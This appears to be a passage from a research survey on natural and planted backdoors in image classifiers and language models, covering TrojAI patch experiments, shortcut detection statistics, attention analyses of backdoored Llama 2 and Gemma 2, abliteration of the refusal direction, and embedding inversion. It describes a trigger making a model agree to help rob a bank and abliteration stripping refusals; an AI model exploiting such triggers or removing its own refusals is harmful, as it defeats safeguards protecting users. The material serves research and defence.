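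A separate experiment tested whether clean models have weaknesses that an attacker could use like a trigger. It used the traffic sign classifiers from Round 11. For each model, the testers optimised patches in three sizes and two positions, with five attempts each, to make the model misread signs consistently. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, much like the triggers planted in that round.

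Large patches fooled clean and backdoored models alike, as expected, since a patch that covers more than half of a sign nearly replaces it. The only small patches on signs that worked more than 80% of the time were on backdoored models, and many of those were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the testers attacked a class that had a planted trigger, 73% of these highly effective patches led to the same wrong answer as the trigger. When the testers excluded such cases, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable, and no small patch on a sign reached an 80% success rate, whereas planted triggers in TrojAI worked almost every time.

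Clean models had natural weaknesses, but these were milder than planted ones. Patches of plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar sign were much less effective than optimised patches, so covering part of a sign was rarely enough by itself.

The experiment doesn't show whether the detectors' false alarms were related to these weaknesses. Round 11 had only one candidate among its 108 clean models, so the testers could not compare candidates with the rest. They also didn't report what share of candidates an attacker could exploit.

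### Finding shortcuts by ordinary testing

Reese and colleagues also describe a way to look for shortcuts directly. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate sports fields with schools. Someone who knew this could build a football pitch on a military base to make the classifier mistake the base for a school.

Their method compares a model's error rate on one class of image under two conditions, such as clear and cloudy skies. If the error rates are $p$ and $p'$ on $n$ and $n'$ images, and $p^*$ is the error rate on all of them together, the score is

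$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1 - p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

With 1,000 images in each group and error rates of 30% and 20%, $z$ is 5.2. Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2 or below −2.

The testers tried this on a model that sorts satellite images into about 60 types of place with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for images taken between eight and nine o'clock compared with all the others, and −15.5 for images from one band of longitudes. They had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, which exaggerates the score, but chance is very unlikely to explain a score that extreme.

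The cause is less clear. The method assumes that conditions such as time and place are independent of each other, which may not be true in satellite images. A satellite often passes over a region at about the same time of day, so the two scores could reflect a single effect. An attacker also could not easily move a base to a different longitude. The result is a useful starting point for improving the classifier, but Reese and colleagues did not turn it into an attack.

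This method needs labelled images with records of when and where they were taken, and it does not involve inspecting the model's internals. Someone with only a downloaded model file could not use it.

### Language models

Natural backdoors in language models have received much less attention. An example might be a phrase that happens to appear mostly in toxic text and makes a model produce toxic output whenever a user writes it. The TrojAI report has a chapter on the subject, but its experiments used only models with planted backdoors.

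In those experiments, researchers measured how much attention each word received. A backdoored Llama 2 model refused a request for help with robbing a bank but agreed when the request included the trigger, which received a large share of the attention. In Gemma 2, a trigger word received more attention in the model trained to react to it than in a clean model or one with a different trigger, across five prompts for each trigger. The researchers present this as groundwork for studying natural backdoors, but it can't yet be used to find them, since they had to know the trigger before measuring the attention it received.

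Studies of activations have been more productive. Apart from probes that predict wrong answers, the best-known result is Arditi and colleagues' 2024 finding that refusal in many chat models depends on a single internal direction. This makes refusal fragile, and abliteration exploits that weakness by removing the direction.

### Whether the tools help people find flaws

A tool can detect a real flaw and still be useless if nobody understands its output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted triggers that a person would recognise in image classifiers and tested whether interpretability tools helped people identify them. Some of the tools highlight the parts of an existing image that influenced the model's answer, and these often failed even on images that contained the trigger. Feature synthesis tools generate new images that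 produce a particular answer, so the assessor doesn't need an image that already contains the flaw. This is an important advantage with accidental flaws, because the assessor doesn't know which images to collect.

Casper and colleagues had to plant the flaws to know which answers were correct. AuditBench, the newer collection of language models with hidden behaviours, has the same limitation. A tool that does badly on planted flaws is unlikely to do better on natural ones, but a good score is weaker evidence of how it would perform on them. Planted flaws tend to be distinct and reliable, while the TrojAI patches suggest that natural flaws often lack both qualities.

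Researchers could get closer to real conditions by letting the flaw arise during training instead of editing the model or adding a trigger. They could train some classifiers on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass, without telling the assessors, and train others on balanced photographs for comparison. The researchers would know which shortcut to expect and could confirm it by testing the classifiers on pictures of cows on beaches.

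### What stored embeddings reveal

Embeddings can also expose the text they were made from. Many companies convert documents into vectors and store the vectors in a database so that a search can find texts with similar meanings. The vectors hold much of the documents' content, so an attacker who copies them may be able to work out what the documents said. This is called embedding inversion. In 2025, Jha and colleagues showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that an attacker could extract sensitive information from the vectors alone, without access to the model that produced them.

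This is a privacy flaw in the system that stores the vectors. The embedding model may be working as intended, since a vector must keep some of a document's meaning to be useful for search. The remedy is to protect the database as carefully as the documents, and inspecting the model for backdoors or glitch tokens would not help.
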